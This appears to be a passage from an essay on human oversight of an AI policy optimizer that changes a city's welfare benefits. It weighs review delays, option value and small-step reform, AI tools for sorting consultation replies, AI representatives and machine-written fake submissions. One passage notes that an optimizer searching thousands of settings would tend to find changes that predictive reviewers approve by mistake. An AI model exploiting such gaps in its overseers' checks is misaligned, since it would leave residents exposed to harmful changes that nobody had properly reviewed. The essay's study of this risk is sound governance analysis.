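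To test its reviews, a council could ask auditors to slip in proposals with known flaws and make sure none takes effect. Counting approvals isn't enough, because a council that approves everything may have excellent proposals or may not be reading them. If members caught 4 of 20 flawed proposals, the best estimate of q would be 0.2, though the true value could plausibly range from about 0.06 to 0.44. Auditors should repeat the test every year, because Spatola's work suggests that attention declines as people get used to a system.

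As the optimizer improves, it makes fewer errors (p falls), and reviewers who seldom see an error may also catch a smaller share of them (q falls). If p falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and q from 0.5 to 0.2, the longest worthwhile wait shrinks from two months to about four days. Shortening the wait that much would be a mistake if the remaining errors were as serious as Vioxx. If a harmful change did 50 times as much harm per year as a good change did good, a wait of up to seven months would still be worthwhile.

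### Changes that cannot be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that uncertainty is an added reason for caution when a decision is irreversible. They were writing about the development of natural areas. If a government preserves a valley this year, it can still build a dam next year, but if it floods the valley, it can't choose again when it learns more. The benefit of being able to decide later, with better information, is called option value.

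Suppose the optimizer proposes that the city sell its homeless shelters and spend the money on rent support. The sale would save 1 million in the first year. By the end of that year, the city will learn from a neighbouring city's results whether rent support works as well as shelters. If it does, the sale will bring another 12 million. If it doesn't, the city will lose 10 million, because it could never afford to buy the buildings back. The two outcomes are equally likely.

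| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 1 + (0.5 × 12) − (0.5 × 10) | 2 million |
| Wait, then sell only if the results are good | 0.5 × 12 | 6 million |
| Sell now, if the city could cancel the sale free of charge | 1 + (0.5 × 12) | 7 million |

Selling now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth three times as much. If the city could cancel the sale, it would have no reason to wait.

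Waiting has option value only if the council learns something in the meantime. If no results were due from the other city, the council would face the same gamble a year later, worth 1 million without the first year's saving, so it would do better to sell now. A council that postpones an irreversible decision should say what it expects to learn and by when.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If recipients lose their homes while the council studies a higher payment, a later increase may not get those homes back. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports whichever choice leaves more options open, which may mean acting rather than waiting.

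### Small steps instead of a long wait

A city can often learn more by trying a small change than by waiting. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't compare every possible policy against every value the public holds. He thought they should compare a few options that differ slightly from the present policy, try one, and correct it when it goes wrong. A small step is less likely to cause a lasting disaster, and its results help officials choose the next one.

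The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland made a related argument in 1995, when formerly communist countries were deciding how fast to reform their economies. A government that starts with part of a reform can learn early whether it is working and reverse it more easily if it isn't. People who doubt the reform may also be more willing to let it begin.

Suppose a reform of a city's benefits has an even chance of success and is worth 100 if it works. If it fails, undoing the whole reform costs 40, but undoing the first half costs 10. Starting with the first half shows whether the reform works, but it delays the rest, so a successful reform is worth 90. Introducing the whole reform at once has an expected value of (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 40), or 30. Starting with the first half has an expected value of (0.5 × 90) − (0.5 × 10), or 40.

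The gradual approach loses its advantage if the parts of the reform work only together. If the reform combines training courses with childcare, and parents can't attend the courses without childcare, offering the courses alone will show very little about whether the reform works. The city would then have to decide on the second half knowing little more than it did at the start, and the gradual approach would be worth (0.5 × 90) − (0.5 × 40), or 25. Introducing the whole reform at once would be better.

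Small steps also make harm harder to detect. Researchers need about a hundred times as many people to measure an effect one tenth as large with the same confidence. A series of tiny harmful changes could therefore go unnoticed for years. Each step would then have a small h but a large L in the break-even formula.

The city could instead try the full change on a tenth of recipients. If harm is proportional to the size of the change, this risks no more total harm than making a tenth of the change for everyone, and the effect on each person is ten times as large. But neighbours in the same situation would get different treatment. The council would need to justify that publicly, choose people at random and compensate anyone who was worse off.

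### A parking price, a disability rule and an epidemic measure

The right wait varies enormously between policies. The figures in this table are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the method.

| Change | Share harmful (p) | Share caught (q) | Harm compared with benefit (h/b) | Time before reversal (L) | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parking price rises by $0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 28 days | 6 days |
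| A questionnaire replaces medical assessments for a disability benefit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 years | 18 months |
| Indoor restaurants close for three weeks in an epidemic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 21 days | Under 3 days |

Changes to the parking price shouldn't have to wait for a council meeting, even if the system is wrong three times in ten. Drivers respond quickly, and the city can count the empty spaces and reverse a change four weeks later. Limiting each change to $0.25 reduces the harm in the meantime. The council should spend its time on the pricing formula, because a count of parked cars won't show that home carers can no longer afford to visit their clients.

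The disability rule deserves a much longer wait. Someone who wrongly loses the benefit may lose most of their income, whereas a good change might only spare claimants an unpleasant appointment. Mistakes can also last for years. Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income figures to demand money from people who had received welfare. It ran for about four years before the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

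An eighteen-month wait is worthwhile only if the review catches at least 40 per cent of harmful changes. If it catches 10 per cent, the longest worthwhile wait is four and a half months. The city should therefore use the time to improve the review. It could score 2,000 claimants with the questionnaire while still paying them according to the medical assessment, so nobody would lose money during the test. Doctors and disabled people's organizations could then study the cases where the two results differ, and the council could base its vote on real cases instead of a forecast.

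Small steps are less useful here. Starting with new claimants would protect people who already receive the benefit, but a new claimant whom the questionnaire wrongly rejects may lose just as much. Debt and eviction can outlast the mistake that caused them, so the option-value argument also favours testing the questionnaire before it affects anyone's payment. A change that only made more people eligible would need a shorter wait, because the main risk would be overspending.

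In an epidemic, even the wait of under three days in the table may be too long. In the formula, each day of delay does the same harm, but if infections double every five days, a ten-day wait leaves four times as many people infected. Option value doesn't automatically favour waiting, because deaths are irreversible, and so are some of the harms of a closure, such as a restaurant going bankrupt.

Small steps may not work either. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others. A measure that prevents 20 per cent of infections reduces this to 1.2, so the epidemic keeps growing, while one that prevents 40 per cent reduces it to 0.9, so the epidemic shrinks. If a step cap allowed only the weaker measure at first, restaurants would lose money while infections continued to rise.

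The council should let officials close the restaurants at once but make the closure expire after three weeks unless members vote to renew it. Members could then review the closure while it was in force, using data on infections and lost income that nobody had at the start. If the optimizer instead proposed a permanent power to close businesses, a mistake could last for years, and the council would have good reason to wait much longer before agreeing.

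## Could public deliberation be made faster instead?

A city could try to speed up human review of the policy optimizer instead of slowing the optimizer down. If a review that now takes thirteen weeks took one, the council would keep its oversight and recipients would get improvements twelve weeks sooner. How much time a city can save depends on which parts of the review are slow.

Residents first need notice of a proposal. They then read and discuss it, while those who dislike it organize opposition. Officials read the replies, and the council decides. Some of these steps overlap. The claimants' group described earlier needed about eight weeks to hold its monthly meeting and collect signatures, and other residents could read and argue about the proposal during those weeks.

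| Part of the review | Weeks now | Weeks if AI sorts the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Residents learn of the proposal | 1 | 1 |
| Residents read and discuss it, and opponents organize | 8 | 8 |
| Officials read and sort the replies | 3 | ½ |
| The council debates and votes | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10½ |

These figures are assumptions, but three weeks for sorting replies is realistic. British ministries run about 600 public consultations a year, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* estimates that AI could save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year. That is 125 working days per consultation, or about three weeks for a team of eight.

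### Sorting 50,000 replies in two hours

The government hopes to save that time with Consult, a tool built by the Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers. Consult reads all the replies to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit the list, and a language model then labels each reply with the themes it mentions. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up. Officials still write the report. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool, describes the tool as automating only the initial phase of the analysis.

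In 2025 the Independent Water Commission used Consult in its review of water regulation in England and Wales. The UK government reported that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts must have checked only a sample. According to an archived government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, analysis by hand takes months and can cost £100,000 per consultation.

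The whole exercise took much longer than two hours. The Independent Water Commission (2025) accepted responses for eight weeks, until 23 April, and published its final summary on 21 July, almost thirteen weeks later. If sorting by hand would have added two months, Consult shortened the process by about 30 per cent. Policy experts still read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one. After the final report, the British and Welsh governments had to respond and consult the public again on their proposals, according to the commission's *Independent Commission for Water*.

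Other departments are trying similar tools. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot of a tool that groups and summarizes what residents and developers write about local plans, so that planning officers have more time for judgement.

### How accurate is the sorting?

The government reported that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison overstates Consult's advantage, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. If a third group of people gave exactly the same labels as each expert group 55 per cent of the time, it could match at least one of them in up to 77.5 per cent of cases. Consult's lead over people may therefore be only about five points.

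The F1 score is a fairer measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a labeller misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

The Incubator for AI ran a larger test on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Consult scored 0.816 when compared with a reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 when compared with each other. But the reviewers saw Consult's labels before they decided, and half of their checks took 19 seconds or less. The two scores also come from different rounds. Consult's score comes from the second round, which may have been easier because experts had given feedback on the list of themes after the first. On replies from an organized campaign, Consult scored 0.42 to 0.46 in the first round and about 0.86 in the second.

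Tests of a similar tool give some idea of how much it matters whether people see the machine's answer first. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the tool found about 75 per cent of the themes that people had found working without it, and its labels scored 0.75. When staff started from the tool's output and corrected it, the figures were 90 per cent and 0.93. The two tests used different consultations, so other factors may explain some of the gap.

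The developers of these tools ran all of those tests. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside view, though it tested four general-purpose language models and not Consult. The models read 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. On average, each model correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule at least 92 per cent of the time. But they organized the arguments very differently. One found 137 themes on average and another 237, though some of the difference may be only in wording. Deep disagreements disappeared when the researchers gave the models an expert's list of 17 categories, but Najera and colleagues think the list merely hid those disagreements.

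They recommend running several models and having people check the comments on which the models disagree. A council could afford this, since four runs at the price of the water review would cost less than £1,000.

Missing rare arguments is a bigger worry than making small errors in counting. The Incubator for AI found that corrections by reviewers barely changed the ranking of themes, but it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of replies. Suppose 60 of 2,000 replies, or 3 per cent, warn the imaginary city that a higher payment would make some families lose their free school meals. That warning may be the most useful thing the council learns, so officials should read at least one reply on every theme, however rare.

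### The Habermas Machine

Consult sorts what people have already written. A team at Google DeepMind, led by Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker, tested whether AI could also help people agree, and published the experiment in *Science* in October 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can justify political decisions.

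Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counted those predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. Members then criticized the winning draft, and the system wrote a new one.

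More than 5,000 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the machine might not beat a professional. Group members also never talked to each other, and the machine did not check their facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that the city's budget was about to double, the machine would have helped them agree on a plan the city couldn't afford.

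A statement can also win support by being vague. Recipients and taxpayers might all accept that the payment "should be fair and affordable", but the council would still not know whether to set it at 90 or 110.

The Habermas Machine saves time mainly for whoever would otherwise write the group's statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes online deliberation as a loop in which people propose ideas, react to others' ideas, and see a summary that prompts new ones. Software can write the summary in seconds and choose which ideas to show each person, since nobody can read thousands. But people still have to write and react in every round, and Grossi expects large deliberations to run for a long time.

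### Representatives that negotiate at machine speed

A more radical proposal would take people out of most rounds. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that AI will act faster than democratic institutions can respond. In one of their examples, a powerful company's AI system secures permits for a construction project that displaces many people before they can object. They suggest that AI representatives with models of what the public values could negotiate limits on such projects in real time.

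These representatives would need more than a record of which options people preferred in the past. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which also record why something matters to a person and separate lasting values from passing wishes. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. Software combines these judgements into a "moral graph" and identifies the values that participants consider wisest. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That trial concerned how ChatGPT should answer difficult personal questions, so it can't show that people would accept a cut to their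 benefits if it were decided this way.

In the imaginary city, an interview might reveal that a recipient cares most about staying near her mother. If the optimizer proposed a higher payment that ended sooner, her representative could object that she might have to give up her flat before her first wages arrived. Thousands of representatives could agree on a compromise that same afternoon.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical. They want protection against manipulation and representatives who give reasons that people can audit. They leave open whether the method would work for larger and more diverse populations, and how representatives could remain legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee in real time. A council deciding whether to let such a system change benefits every week would need an answer to the second question.

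### How much power would the process hold?

A faster process gives the public no more control if officials can ignore the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six "Democracy Levels" by how much power an authority has given to a democratic process. The paper is mainly about decisions on AI, but the levels also apply to the imaginary city.

| Level | Power of the public process | Example in the imaginary city |
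|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The benefits office sets the payment alone |
| 1 | It informs the decision | The council reads a summary of residents' views |
| 2 | Its decision takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure | A residents' jury sets the payment, but the council may veto it |
| 3 | Its decision is binding | The council can't veto the jury |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically under set conditions | Any cut above 5 per cent goes to the jury |
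| 5 | It also decides when and how to use such processes | Residents' bodies can change the 5 per cent threshold |

The water review was at level 1 because the public's responses informed recommendations that the two governments could accept or reject. Consult made that process faster without giving the public more power. The Habermas Machine would also be at level 1 if a council merely received its statements.

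AI representatives could operate at any level. If the council treated their agreement as advice, they would have no more power than an opinion poll. If their agreement set the payment automatically, they would be at level 3, and a mistake could take effect before anyone had read about it.

Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving binding power to a process that is not good enough. They ask, among other things, whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, whether the process can resist manipulation, and whether the public is aware of it. Interviews with a random sample of residents might make AI representatives reflect the population. But residents who don't know what was negotiated in their name are neither informed nor deliberating, so I would keep AI representatives at level 1 until they have a long record of agreeing with juries of real residents.

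### What if machines write the submissions?

AI makes it easier to read large numbers of public comments, but also to write them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on net neutrality. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7 million that one college student had submitted with software. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 computer-written comments to a consultation on Idaho's health programme for poor people, more than half the comments it received. When he asked people to tell such comments from real ones, they did no better than chance.

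Accurate sorting does not protect against fake replies. Suppose 1,200 of 2,000 genuine replies oppose a cut in the payment, and someone then submits 3,000 fake replies in favour. The share of replies opposing the cut falls from 60 per cent to 24 per cent, even if the tool sorts every reply correctly.

The best response is to stop using consultations to measure how many people hold an opinion. A random survey of 1,000 people can measure that to within about three percentage points, however many submissions arrive. The city should survey recipients separately, because a sample of all residents would include very few of them. Officials can then use the consultation to look for arguments and facts, which are equally useful whether one person or a thousand people submit them.

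The water review shows why this matters even when nobody cheats. The Independent Water Commission reported that 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. Campaign participants have every right to be heard, but they aren't a random sample of the public. The Commission analysed two of the campaigns separately and noted where campaigns had greatly increased the number of answers to a question.

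A survey won't stop someone from submitting 3,000 different arguments, each with an invented fact that officials have to check. The city could accept only one submission from each verified resident, but identity checks might exclude homeless people, whom its rules already overlook. It could instead check identities only when a consultation received far more replies than usual, and let local charities vouch for people without documents. A city can therefore manage a flood of submissions if it doesn't treat their number as a measure of public support, though checking claims may use up some of the time that AI saves.

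### Is a predicted opinion good enough?

People often change their minds when they hear other views. In the Habermas Machine experiment, participants' opinions moved closer together, so a system that had predicted their first opinions would have misjudged some of their final ones. Deliberation can also create new solutions instead of merely combining what people already know, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

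Edelman and colleagues similarly criticize systems that guess from past preferences what the public would approve. They argue that such systems lack accountability and assume that preferences stay the same. They propose modeling values instead, which change more slowly. For example, a recipient's wish to live near her mother may last for years, even if her view of a particular payment changes in a week.

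This helps, but people with the same values can still disagree about a policy. Of two recipients who both want security, one may prefer higher payments and the other payments that last longer, and either might change their mind after talking to someone who had just found work.

Errors would also add up. If representatives correctly predicted a jury's verdict 90 per cent of the time, and the optimizer made thirteen changes between council meetings, the chance of at least one wrong verdict would be about 75 per cent. It could be higher, because an optimizer searching thousands of settings for one the representatives would accept would tend to find those they accept by mistake.

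Using predictions to flag changes for review is safer than using them to approve changes. Whenever the representatives predicted that many people would object to a change, it could go to a jury of residents. A mistaken flag would then cause only some delay. The council should also send the jury a random selection of the changes that were not flagged, to find out how often the representatives fail to predict an objection.

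### Can people organize faster?

Software can help opponents too. On the day it proposes a change, the city could message every recipient in their own language, showing how much they would gain or lose. That might reduce the notice period from a week to a day for most people, though anyone without a phone would still need a letter. A claimants' group could use a chatbot to understand the proposal and draft its petition in an hour.

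The group's members still have to decide whether they agree with the petition. Someone with two jobs may be free only on Sundays, and people who have never met may need several conversations before they trust each other enough to campaign together. The tests of Consult measured how well software and officials label replies, so they can't show how much a city could shorten these eight weeks.

The timing of replies doesn't show how long people need either, because people tend to finish things shortly before a deadline. If the city allowed only four weeks, most replies might arrive in week four, and officials could wrongly conclude that four weeks were enough. A better test would be to vary the deadline between similar proposals and count how many affected people and groups manage to respond. Until a city has run this test, it should keep the eight-week period.

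### How much shorter could the interval be?

In the city's timetable, faster sorting cuts a review from thirteen weeks to ten and a half. If the council starts each review when the last one ends, the interval between reviews also falls by two and a half weeks, or about a fifth. If a change is worth 10,000 WELLBYs a year, making it two and a half weeks sooner gains about 480 WELLBYs.

AI also makes reviews cheaper, which is a reason to hold them more often. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. If the cost of a £2 million review fell by 60 per cent, the best interval between reviews, by the formula given earlier, would fall from six and a half weeks to about four. But software doesn't reduce the value of the time residents spend. If a review cost £10 million, of which only £2 million was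 for officials' work, saving 60 per cent of that £2 million would shorten the best interval only from about fourteen and a half weeks to thirteen and a half.

A four-week interval would also be hard to combine with reviews that last ten and a half weeks, because two or three consultations would always be open at once and the claimants' group would face a new proposal at every monthly meeting. For a council that now reviews policy every thirteen weeks, the evidence therefore supports an interval of ten or eleven weeks, and only if sorting replies currently takes about three weeks. If a clerk can read the council's 40 replies in an afternoon, using AI to sort them would not justify a shorter interval.
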